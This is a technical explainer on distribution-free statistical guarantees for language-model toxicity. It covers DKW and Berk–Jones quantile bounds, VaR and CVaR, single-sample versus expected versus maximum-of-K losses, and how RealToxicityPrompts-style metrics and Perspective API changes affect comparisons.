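# Two Sources of Randomness in Language Model Harm Guarantees: User Prompts and Sampled Responses

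## How a statistical harm guarantee for a language model works

A statistical harm guarantee for a language model is an upper limit on how harmful the model's outputs are across a population of users, together with a stated chance that the limit is wrong. A typical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the toxicity score is at most 0.05 in at least 92.5% of cases. A developer obtains the guarantee by running the model on a sample of realistic user prompts, scoring the outputs with an automatic classifier, and applying a statistical inequality to the scores. The resulting bound is distribution-free, meaning that it assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, and it requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

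*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gave a general method for keeping an error rate below a chosen level when a developer tunes a machine learning model on held-out data. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) extended this control from averages to quantiles and tail averages, and tested it on image and text classifiers. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applied both methods to language models, using the bounds to choose a system prompt, the fixed instruction that a deployer adds to every user prompt.

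Language models add a source of randomness that ordinary classifiers don't have. A classifier always gives the same output for the same image, so only the image varies. A chatbot can answer the same user prompt politely one time and offensively the next, so both the user prompt and the sampled response vary. The bounds use only a list of numbers, one for each user prompt, and don't depend on how the developer obtained them.

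### From a user prompt to a loss

Take a single case. A user sends a question about getting back at a neighbour. The deployer's software puts the system prompt in front of it, and the model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

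$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The number $T$ is the temperature, which the deployer sets. Suppose that only two tokens have any real chance of opening the response: one that begins a refusal, with score 2, and one that begins a set of instructions, with score 1. At $T = 1$ the refusal has probability 0.73. At $T = 0.5$ it has probability 0.88, and at $T = 0.25$ it has 0.98. As $T$ approaches 0, the most probable token takes all the probability. Always taking that token is greedy decoding, and in principle it leaves each user prompt with one possible response. (In practice, rounding on parallel hardware can still flip a near-tie.)

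Deployers usually run chatbots somewhere in between. For example, *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sampled from LLaMA 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8 with a "top-p" of 0.95, which restricts each draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. With those settings, the toy model above would open with instructions in about 22% of runs, and the rest of each response would follow from that opening.

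Once the response is complete, an automatic scorer rates it. Both Zollo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use Detoxify, an open-source classifier that scores a text's toxicity. The score becomes the loss, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more harmful responses. If a metric gives higher scores to better responses, as with a quality score between 0 and 1, the developer first subtracts the score from 1.

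From here on, the statistics concern only this number. If the scorer misses a politely worded but dangerous answer, the loss is close to 0 and the case counts as harmless under the guarantee. Zollo and colleagues list this among the limitations of their framework. The scale is also a problem, since Chen and colleagues point out that a toxicity score of 0.85 might be unacceptable in an office and unremarkable in historical research. The limit of 0.05 in the opening example therefore applies to Detoxify's output, and how much harm it corresponds to is a separate empirical question.

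### Three random draws

Chance enters this process at three points, and a good deal of confusion about harm guarantees comes from running them together.

A statistical harm guarantee involves three random draws. The prompt draw determines which user prompt arrives, out of everything that the deployer's users might send. The response draw determines which of its possible responses the model samples for that user prompt. (Chen and colleagues want to control the ratings that people would give, so they add the rater's own variability as a further source of chance. A fixed classifier removes this variability.) The calibration draw happens before deployment, when the developer collects n user prompts, runs the model on them and records the losses. These n cases are the calibration set, and a different set would have given different losses and a different bound.

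The prompt draw and the response draw together determine what happens to users. The calibration draw determines whether the developer has measured it well. A guarantee has the form

$$\mathbb{P}_S\big(R \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $R$ is some summary of the losses across the whole population, α is the highest value of that summary that the developer will tolerate, and the subscript $S$ marks that the probability runs over the calibration set alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues attach this remark to their definition of risk control, and Zollo and colleagues repeat it for system prompts: δ is the chance that the calibration data happen to be unrepresentative, so that the developer approves a system prompt whose true risk is above α.

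If a thousand developers each had the same model and a fresh calibration set, then with δ = 0.05 at most about fifty of them should publish a false limit. Any one developer's limit is either true or false, and the developer cannot tell which from their own calibration data.

In the opening example, 92.5% is the share of deployment cases that the guarantee covers, and 95% is the level of confidence in the calibration. The 95% does not mean that 5% of users will see toxic output. The guarantee sets no limit on losses in the remaining 7.5% of cases, where they may be anything up to 1. Zollo and colleagues warn that their bounds give no assurance about any individual user.

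A calibration set consists of n sampled prompts and a sampled response to each, so it can make the model look safer than it is in two ways. The prompts may be unusually mild, or the prompts may be typical but the responses unusually harmless. The failure probability δ accounts for both.

### Loss, risk measure, VaR and CVaR

A risk measure summarises the losses from every case in a population as one number. The most familiar risk measure is the mean. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) defines risk this way, as the loss averaged over the randomness in a single test point. The mean is often the wrong summary for harm, because a model that is appalling in one case out of a hundred and harmless in the rest has a low mean loss.

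Two alternatives come from finance. Write $F(x)$ for the share of the population with a loss of at most $x$. The value at risk at level β, or VaR, is the β-quantile of the loss:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta = F^{-1}(\beta) = \inf\{x : F(x) \ge \beta\}$$

That is the smallest value that at least a share β of the population does not exceed. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst 1−β share:

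$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 F^{-1}(p)\,dp$$

Suppose the population consists of ten equally likely cases, with losses 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90. The mean is 0.131. At β = 0.8, the VaR is the eighth smallest loss, 0.05, and the CVaR is the average of the two largest, 0.60. If the worst loss drops from 0.90 to 0.30, the CVaR halves to 0.30, but the VaR stays at 0.05 because it depends only on the loss at the 80% mark.

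With finitely many cases, the cut-off can fall partway through one. At β = 0.85, the worst 15% consists of the whole top case and half of the next, so the integral gives (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30) / 0.15 = 0.70. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) develop the theory for such distributions, which arise whenever a model relies on scenarios or finite samples, and stress that CVaR measures dangers beyond VaR.

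The mean, VaR and CVaR are all weighted averages of the quantile function $F^{-1}$. The mean weights all quantiles equally, VaR puts all the weight on one quantile, and CVaR weights the quantiles from β to 1 equally. Snell and colleagues use this fact to bound all such risk measures together. Averaging an upper bound on the whole quantile function with the right weights gives an upper bound on any of these measures, so a developer can use one calibration set for all of them with no further statistical correction. If a regulator later asked about a different quantile, the developer could answer from the same data.

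### A quantile bound from sorted losses

The remaining task is to bound the quantile function from n observed losses. The simplest tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, from 1956. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the calibration losses that are at most $x$. In its one-sided form, the inequality limits how far this observed share can run ahead of the true one, at the worst point on the whole scale:

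$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sup_x \big[F_n(x) - F(x)\big] > \varepsilon\Big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The formula holds for any δ up to one half. For n = 3500 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/7000) ≈ 0.0207. So with probability at least 95% over the calibration draw, the true share of the population below any threshold is at most 2.07 percentage points smaller than the share in the sample.

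To turn this into a bound on a quantile, sort the losses from smallest to largest and write $X_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th smallest. At least $k$ of the n losses are at or below $X_{(k)}$, so the observed share there is at least $k/n$, and the true share is at least $k/n - \varepsilon$. If that is β or more, then $X_{(k)}$ is at least as large as the β-quantile. The smallest $k$ that works is

$$k = \lceil n(\beta + \varepsilon)\rceil$$

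With β = 0.925 this comes to 3500 × 0.9457 = 3309.9, rounded up to 3310, so the 3310th smallest loss is the upper bound on VaR at 0.925. Without the allowance for sampling error that gives 95% confidence, the developer would have used the 3238th smallest loss, which is 72 places lower.

In the opening example, the developer can certify a toxicity limit of 0.05 for 92.5% of cases if at most 190 of the 3500 calibration losses exceed 0.05. That is 5.4% of the sample, while the guarantee allows up to 7.5% of the population to exceed the limit.

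All of this assumes that the developer chose one system prompt before looking at the calibration losses. If the developer instead tries several and keeps whichever looks best, each additional candidate is another chance for a prompt to pass by luck. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this as a multiple testing problem. For each candidate, they test the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α by computing how surprising the calibration losses would be if the hypothesis were true, and they keep only the candidates for which they can reject it. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidate system prompts, each one gets δ = 0.0025, the margin grows from 0.0207 to 0.0293, and the bound on the 92.5% quantile moves up to the 3340th smallest loss. The developer can then choose any of the remaining candidates, such as the most helpful one,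 even on the basis of the same data.

The Bonferroni correction is overly strict when there are many candidates. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed sequence testing, in which the developer ranks the candidates in advance, tests them in order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first one that fails. This works well only if the ranking puts promising candidates early, and the ranking cannot use the calibration data.

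### What the same margin does to CVaR

A margin of two percentage points matters little for the mean and for VaR. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, adds the same 0.0207 to the average calibration loss. The margin causes much bigger problems for CVaR.

The DKW argument bounds the quantile at level $p$ by the loss in position $n(p+\varepsilon)$, rounded up, in the sorted list. Once $p$ passes 1−ε, or 97.93% in this example, that position lies beyond the 3500th and last loss. The inequality therefore allows for up to 2.07% of the population to have losses larger than any in the sample. The developer knows only that these losses cannot exceed 1, so the only safe course is to set them all to 1. Snell and colleagues prove that this yields a valid bound.

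VaR at 0.925 never touches this region. CVaR at 0.925 averages over the worst 7.5% of the population, and the unseen 2.07% is more than a quarter of it. The bound is therefore at least

$$\frac{0.0207 \times 1}{0.075} \approx 0.276$$

whatever the calibration losses were. If all 3500 responses had a toxicity score of exactly 0, the developer could certify a VaR of 0 at the 92.5% level but could not certify a CVaR below about 0.28. With the correction for 20 candidates, the floor rises to 0.39.

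More data lowers the floor slowly, because the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Lowering the floor to 0.05, the tolerance in the opening example, requires a margin of 0.00375, and therefore roughly 106,500 calibration cases, all with zero loss. The floor depends on the inequality, though, and a better inequality lowers it considerably.

### Tighter bounds in the tail

DKW allows the same margin everywhere on the scale, but the actual uncertainty varies. Let $u_k = F(X_{(k)})$ be the true share of the population at or below the $k$-th smallest calibration loss. When the losses have a continuous distribution, $u_k$ behaves exactly like the $k$-th smallest of n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it follows a Beta(k, n−k+1) distribution. For n = 3500, its standard deviation is about 0.0085 in the middle of the list, 0.0045 around the 92.5% mark, and 0.0003 at the very top. A constant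 margin of 0.0207 is a sensible size for the middle, but at the top it is about seventy times the standard deviation. Statisticians have long known that the related Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has this weakness. Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, note its low power in the tails and recommend a statistic that Berk and Jones proposed in 1979.

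The Berk–Jones bound replaces the constant margin with one that varies by position. For every $k$ it sets a floor $b_k$ so that the true share $u_k$ falls below $b_k$ with the same small probability $s$. A computer then finds the value of $s$ for which the chance that at least one $u_k$ falls below its floor is δ. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, with $b_k$ in place of $k/n - \varepsilon$. This takes more computation than a square root, but as Zollo and colleagues point out, the developer runs it only once for a given n and δ.

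The effect on CVaR can be worked out for the largest loss. All n calibration cases fall within a fraction $u$ of the population with probability $u^n$, so $b_n = s^{1/n}$. The value of $s$ must lie between δ/n and δ, because failure probabilities of δ/n at each of the n positions add up to at most δ, and a probability above δ at any one position would exceed the overall limit. For n = 3500 and δ = 0.05, the unseen share of the population is between 0.09% and 0.32%, compared with 2.07% under DKW. The floor on CVaR at 0.925 drops from 0.276 to between 0.011 and 0.042.

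No distribution-free method can do better than the lower of those two figures. Suppose that 0.0856% of user prompts lead to a loss of 1 and all others to a loss of 0. The true CVaR is 0.0114, but a calibration set of 3500 prompts has a 5% chance of containing none of the bad ones. A method that reported a lower figure from a sample with no losses would be wrong too often in some population close to this one.

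The gain from using Berk–Jones instead of DKW is smaller at the 92.5% quantile. If the developer cares only about that quantile, the best single position, calculated from the binomial distribution, is about the 3264th smallest loss. The Berk–Jones bound has to hold at all positions simultaneously, so it falls higher, between the 3264th and roughly the 3300th. DKW gives the 3310th. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the Berk–Jones band is tighter than the DKW band in the tails but wider around the centre, so a developer who wants to certify a median may still prefer DKW.

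Snell and colleagues measured the difference on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which a model must name the objects. They calibrated on 500 images, chose among 500 settings of the classifier, and bounded the CVaR of the worst 10%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, whose margin is practically that of DKW, averaged 0.971 for settings with a measured CVaR of about 0.23. The floor explains almost all of this, because splitting δ = 0.05 across 500 settings gives a margin of about 0.096, and dividing that by 0.1 gives 0.96 almost regardless of the data. The Berk–Jones bound gave 0.453. A truncated version, which drops the positions below the quantile of interest and uses the whole failure probability for the tail, gave 0.419, still about double the measured value of 0.207. For a single quantile, VaR at 0.9, the single-position bound was best at 0.166, with Berk–Jones at 0.179 and DKW at 0.287.

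Some of the remaining slack comes from bounding every quantile, and therefore every risk measure, at once. Chen and colleagues observe that for any single risk measure, the bound then holds far more often than 1−δ requires. They propose bounding one risk measure at a time by estimating it from the sample and adding a normal-distribution margin based on its estimated standard error. This guarantee is exact only as n goes to infinity. If every harm score in the sample is 0, the estimate and its standard error are both 0, so the method would report a CVaR bound of 0, which the argument above rules out for any finite n.

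*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches on three image or text datasets, using 200 calibration points and a thousand repetitions on each. With truncated Berk–Jones, the risk stayed within its limit in essentially every run (a coverage of 1.000 on all three datasets). The normal-approximation bound for CVaR held in only about 84% of runs, which the paper counts as a failure. The paper's own method uses the fact that n sorted calibration losses divide the scale into n+1 bins, and that every way of distributing a batch of future losses over those bins is equally likely. This method kept a finite-sample guarantee and, on MS-COCO, reduced the average distance between achieved and permitted CVaR from 0.325 to 0.082. The gain may not carry over in full to a language model with a fixed system prompt, because the losses in these experiments came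 from classifiers with an adjustable threshold, which such a model lacks. Either way, Berk–Jones remains sound but conservative.

### What the calibration data must satisfy

None of these inequalities involves the language model. They take n numbers as input and require them to be independent draws from the distribution of losses in deployment. The developer is responsible for meeting that requirement.

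The guarantee requires user prompts from the population that the deployed system will serve. Zollo and colleagues call this a foundational requirement for the whole family of methods. Learn then Test relies on it, and Bravo, Bono and colleagues (2025) work on relaxing it in *High probability risk control under covariate shift*. If a developer calibrates on everyday questions but the system's users try to elicit abusive responses, the bound applies to the wrong population. The prompts may also fail to be independent, even when they come from the right population. If 3500 user prompts come from 100 long conversations, one hostile conversation contributes about 35 similar cases, and the sample carries much less information than 3500 independent prompts would.

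The model and its decoding settings must also stay the same. Zollo and colleagues assume that the temperature, or mix of temperatures, used to produce the calibration losses is also used in deployment. For a model behind a company's interface, they also assume that nobody changes it without the developer's knowledge. The toy model with its two opening tokens shows how much the temperature can matter. Under greedy decoding, it refuses the question about the neighbour every time, and the calibration loss is 0. At a temperature of 0.8, the same model gives instructions in 22% of runs. A calibration under greedy decoding is valid for a product that uses greedy decoding, but it gives no information about how often the model would give instructions in a product that samples.

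Finally, each user prompt must contribute exactly one number to the sorted list. Ten responses to each of 350 user prompts do not give 3500 independent losses. Under greedy decoding, the ten responses would be identical, so the developer would have 350 observations, each repeated ten times. The correct margin for 350 is 0.065, which puts the bound on the 92.5% quantile at the 347th of 350 sorted losses and raises the DKW floor on CVaR to 0.87. Sampled responses differ, but those to the same user prompt are still related, so a DKW or Berk–Jones bound for 3500 independent losses does not apply to them. The developer has to reduce the ten scores for each user prompt to one before sorting, by keeping a single score, taking the average or taking the worst. The bound then holds for the distribution of that number.

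## Three ways to score a user prompt: one response, the average, or the worst

Let $s(x,Y)$ be the harm score, from 0 to 1, of a response $Y$ that the model samples for the user prompt $x$. A developer can turn such scores into one loss per user prompt in three ways:

$$\text{single-sample loss:}\quad L(x)=s(x,Y)$$

$$\text{expected loss:}\quad \bar L(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x,Y)\,\big|\,x\big]$$

$$\text{maximum loss:}\quad M_K(x)=\max_{1\le k\le K}s(x,Y_k)$$

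The single-sample loss is the score of one sampled response to $x$. The expected loss is the average score over every response the model could give to $x$, weighted by probability. The maximum loss is the highest score among K independently sampled responses to $x$.

The three losses can differ widely for the same prompt. At a temperature of 0.8, the toy model answers the question about the neighbour with instructions in 22% of runs. Suppose the scorer gives the instructions 0.9 and a refusal 0. Then the single-sample loss is 0.9 in those runs and 0 in the rest, and the expected loss is 0.20. With K = 10, the maximum loss is 0.9 about 92% of the time. Under greedy decoding, all three losses are 0.

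The single-sample loss scores the reply a user sees. Across all traffic, it gives an operator the rate of harmful replies, which a regulator can compare with complaints. The expected loss tells a user the risk of a question before they ask it, shows an operator which user prompts cause the most harm per thousand arrivals, and lets a regulator check whether some groups of users carry much more risk than others. The maximum loss scores the worst of K responses. It matters to a user who presses "regenerate" until K responses have appeared, an operator worried about the one response that ends up in a newspaper, and a regulator who wants to know what a persistent person can get out of the system.

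The expected loss is fixed for a given user prompt, but a developer can only estimate it by averaging a finite number of scores. The single-response and worst-response losses are easy to observe, but they are random even for a fixed user prompt, so repeating the same calibration could give different numbers.

### Populations A and B

Suppose the scorer marks each response as either toxic (1) or harmless (0). The expected loss of a user prompt is its exceedance probability $p(x)$, the chance that one sampled response is toxic. In population A, every user prompt has a 2% chance of drawing a toxic response. In population B, 2% of user prompts draw a toxic response every time, and the other 98% never do.

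| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample loss | 1 in 2% of cases, otherwise 0 | 1 in 2% of cases, otherwise 0 |
| Expected loss | 0.02 for every user prompt | 1 for 2% of user prompts, 0 for the rest |
| Maximum loss, K = 25 | 40% chance of 1 for every user prompt | 1 for 2% of user prompts, 0 for the rest |

The 40% is $1-0.98^{25}$, rounded from 39.7%. A developer who collects 3500 user prompts and samples one response to each will find about 70 toxic responses in either population. The two lists of losses have the same distribution, so no statistical method that uses only these lists can distinguish A from B. Any bound on VaR or CVaR comes out the same for both.

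The two products are very different for operators and users. In B, an operator who finds the bad 2% of user prompts can block them and remove all the harm, but a user who gets a toxic reply and regenerates it gets another toxic reply. In A, every user prompt is equally likely to get a toxic reply, so blocking some of them only reduces traffic, and the operator has to check responses instead. A user who regenerates gets a harmless reply 98% of the time, but anyone who wants a toxic response can get one from any user prompt with enough attempts.

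A and B are also the two extremes. In a population where $p(x)$ varies, the share of user prompts that give at least one toxic response in K is the average of $1-(1-p(x))^K$ over the population. That expression is concave in $p$. So if the overall rate of toxic responses is $r$, the average is largest when every user prompt has $p(x)=r$, as in A, and smallest when every $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1, as in B:

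$$r\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p(x))^K\big]\;\le\;1-(1-r)^K$$

If we know only that 2% of a product's responses are toxic, the share of user prompts with at least one toxic response in 25 can therefore be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

### Why K belongs in the definition

In population A, the chance that the same model has a maximum loss of 1 is 2% for K = 1, 9.6% for K = 5, 18% for K = 10, 40% for K = 25 and 87% for K = 100. A "maximum toxicity" reported without K therefore has no fixed meaning, and in A a developer could report almost any value by choosing K.

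The same happens with graded scores. If one response scores at most $t$ with probability $F_x(t)$, then K independent responses all score at most $t$ with probability $F_x(t)^K$, which shrinks as K grows. As K goes to infinity, the maximum loss approaches the score of the worst text the model can produce. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so unless the deployer cuts off unlikely tokens (with top-p, for instance), that limit is the same for a question about gardening as for a request for insults.

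Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured this growth on real models in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They generated 10,000 passages from each of five language models without a user prompt, then repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from each model's passages. For GPT-2, the highest toxicity score in a sample averaged 0.44 with 25 passages and 0.65 with 100. For most of the five models, this average exceeded 0.9 within 1,000 passages.

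As the number of sampled responses K grows, the average score settles, but the maximum can keep rising. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares 3 responses with 100 responses per user prompt and finds that estimates of the failure probability stabilise after roughly 20 to 50. A developer using the average can therefore stop sampling once it stabilises. A developer using the maximum has to choose K on some basis other than the data, such as the number of retries the product allows.

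The lowest loss among K responses, or best of K, tends to fall as K grows, and it suits tasks where one success is enough. For example, a programmer can generate ten candidate programs, run the tests on each, and keep one that works. The coding metric pass@10 is based on this idea. If each program works with probability 0.3, at least one of ten works with probability 0.97. This is the same formula that gave 40% for population A, except that the event is now a working program.

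For harm, the best of K is usually far too lenient. A model that gives a toxic response to every user prompt half the time would have a best-of-25 loss of 0 on practically every user prompt. The loss is also 0 in population A, and in B it is 1 for 2% of user prompts. The best of K describes what users see only if the product picks the least harmful response before showing it. Still, *CFL* (2023), which presents a method for steering models away from toxic text, includes a metric that measures, for each user prompt, how much less toxic the least toxic response is than the prompt itself. It also includes a metric that uses the most toxic of 25 responses.

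### Where the maximum comes from

The usual form of the maximum loss in toxicity research comes from Gehman and colleagues. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one with Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Because toxic text is rare, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in total. They used the first half of each sentence as the user prompt, about 12 tokens on average. Around 22,000 of these prompts scored 0.5 or more and counted as toxic, and about 77,000 counted as non-toxic.

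Each model then continued each opening 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, with a top-p of 0.9. Gehman and colleagues computed two metrics from the scores. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among the 25 responses to a user prompt and averages these maxima over all user prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of user prompts for which at least one of the 25 responses scored 0.5 or more.

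| Model | Expected maximum, toxic user prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic user prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic user prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

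These figures are for models that predate today's safety training. The right-hand columns were surprising at the time because every model produced toxic text in about half the cases when given an innocuous half-sentence.

The name "expected maximum toxicity" is easy to misread. The maximum runs over responses, and the expectation runs over user prompts. *ToViLaG* (2023), a study of models that handle images as well as text, spells out the formula for N inputs:

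$$\mathrm{EMT}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le k\le K}s(x_i,y_{i,k})$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the maximum loss over the responses to each user prompt, averaged across user prompts. It can therefore be low for a model that is terrible for a small group of users and harmless for everybody else. Its value is 0.02 in population B and 0.40 in population A.

The 48% figure for GPT-2 is the share of non-toxic user prompts that gave at least one toxic response in 25, but it is easy to misread as the share of toxic responses. By the inequality from two sections ago, the share of toxic responses was between 2.6%, if every user prompt was equally risky, and 48%, if some user prompts always gave toxic responses and the others never did. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) reran GPT-2 with the same top-p and response length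 but only one response per user prompt, and found that about 4.2% of the responses to non-toxic user prompts scored above 0.5.

That is close to the lower end. If all user prompts shared a 4.2% risk, 66% of them would produce at least one toxic response in 25. If a few prompts always produced toxic responses and the rest never did, only 4.2% would. The measured 48% is closer to the first case, so GPT-2 looks more like population A than B, though with real differences between user prompts. The comparison is rough because Surana and colleagues used a later version of the classifier on part of the dataset.

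Taking a maximum also amplifies the scorer's mistakes. RealToxicityPrompts reports that three of its researchers agreed with Perspective on 80% of 100 passages by GPT-2, compared with 88% for text from the web. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then 22% of user prompts that never get a toxic response will still have at least one response flagged in a sample of 25, compared with 1% when only one response is scored.

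These user prompts are also not a sample of real traffic, since half the source sentences were chosen to score above 0.5. In ordinary question answering, the same classifier flags very little. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark, reports toxicity rates below 1% for all models on two of its question-answering sets. On a third set, which consists of stories, several models have rates of 2–3%, though false positives may account for part of that.

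### The same metric with a different K

RealToxicityPrompts became a standard test. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) lists PaLM, Flan-T5, Llama and GPT-4 among the models whose developers used it. Later papers used fewer than the original 25 responses per user prompt. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) uses 20 responses to each of 4,000 user prompts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, uses 10 responses of up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 0.7, and reports both the average toxicity and the expected maximum. It changes the length of the responses as well as their number, and a longer response has more room for an offensive phrase.

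HELM, which compares many models on many tasks, samples 5 responses per prompt. According to AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, a Stanford page that republishes HELM's data, the responses are sampled at a temperature of 0.9, and the results are not directly comparable with the original metrics. For population A, the toxicity probability would be 9.6% with HELM's K of 5 and 40% with the original K.

The differences are not limited to K. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found that HELM's default requests set both top-p and top-k to 1. Top-k restricts each draw to the k most probable tokens, so on any service where it takes precedence over top-p, the five responses are most likely identical and the maximum over them is the loss of a single greedy response. HELM's main metric, the toxic fraction of all responses,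 also counts repeated texts only once but still divides by five. If population B gave the same toxic text every time, its toxic fraction would be 0.4% instead of 2%.

Even the founding paper uses different values of K for different methods. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic, including PPLM, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier while it writes. PPLM took 14 seconds per response, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they sampled only 10 responses per user prompt with it. It had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic user prompts, 0.17, compared with 0.23 for extra training on non-toxic text, which they measured with 25 responses. By the same concavity argument, a toxicity probability of 0.17 with 10 responses could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.37 with 25, so the experiment does not show which of the two methods is better on this metric.

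Similar names can also refer to different metrics. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025), which reduces toxicity by editing a model's internal activations, uses "Tox. Prob." for the share of all outputs that score above 0.5. For population A, that is 2%. The toxicity probability of Gehman and colleagues, which is the chance that a prompt produces a toxic output at least once across its sampled responses, is 40%. A reader who compares the two figures for this same model would wrongly conclude that they describe two models, one twenty times safer than the other.

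### When the scorer changes

All these figures depend on the scorer staying the same, but Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time, and users could not choose an older version.

To see how much this mattered, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published 2020 user prompts with the API in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Much of this change looks like improvement in the API. For example, the 2020 version scored the opening "Are you developing an IoT product" at 0.78, and the 2023 version scored it at 0.02.

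Old and new results are not comparable even when the scorer has improved. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored responses of the 37 models then on HELM. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, which moved 24 models in the ranking, less than six months after HELM's launch. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th place to 23rd. The scores of recently added models did not change, so older models had been at a disadvantage only because HELM had scored them earlier.

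The interval was even shorter for the method UDDIA. Its developers had published an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, and a few months later the same responses scored 23.6%, a fall of 29%. For comparison, extra training on non-toxic text, one of the most effective methods that Gehman and colleagues tested, had lowered GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic user prompts from 0.51 to 0.37, or 27%. An unannounced update to the scorer can thus lower measured toxicity about as much as an effective method does. The update did not shift all methods' scores equally, so a single factor would not correct the old tables. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked worse after rescoring and the extra training looked better.

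Some researchers avoided the problem by replacing the scorer. *Whispering Experts* (2024), which dampens the neurons that respond to toxic text, keeps the 25 responses and the at-least-once metric but uses a separate classifier because Perspective can change without notice. This makes the study repeatable, but its toxicity probability can't be compared with those from other studies.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Gehman and colleagues had treated its score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, unlike any real traffic. On their account, the threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and an expected loss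 of 0.02 on this scale does not mean that 2% of readers would object. They add that the API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which is enough for a 20-token continuation but leaves out most of a 512-token response.

Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how the classifier behaved, but they won't be able to score new responses with it from January 2027.

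This affects harm guarantees as much as rankings. The bound covers only the losses that one version of one scorer assigns, and δ does not account for a change of scorer after calibration. With an open classifier such as Detoxify, a developer can keep a copy of the exact version and use it for as long as the guarantee is in force.

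## What a quantile or CVaR bound certifies under each loss

The inequalities apply to any n independent numbers, so a developer can use them with the single-sample loss, the expected loss or the maximum loss. Bounding the VaR or CVaR of each loss gives six guarantees, which the table lists for a level β and a limit α. All six hold with confidence 1−δ over the calibration draw, and the subscripts mark the other draws that each VaR statement covers.

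| Bound | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, single-sample loss | $\mathbb{P}_{x,Y}\big(s(x,Y)\le\alpha\big)\ge\beta$ | If each user prompt gets one response, at least a share β of responses score at most α. |
| VaR, expected loss | $\mathbb{P}_{x}\big(\bar L(x)\le\alpha\big)\ge\beta$ | At least a share β of user prompts have an average score, over all their possible responses, of at most α. |
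| VaR, maximum loss | $\mathbb{P}_{x,Y_1,\dots,Y_K}\big(M_K(x)\le\alpha\big)\ge\beta$ | If each user prompt gets K responses, at least a share β of user prompts get none that scores above α. |
| CVaR, single-sample loss | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L)\le\alpha$ | The most harmful 1−β share of responses has an average score of at most α. |
| CVaR, expected loss | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\bar L)\le\alpha$ | The riskiest 1−β share of user prompts has an average score, over all their possible responses, of at most α. |
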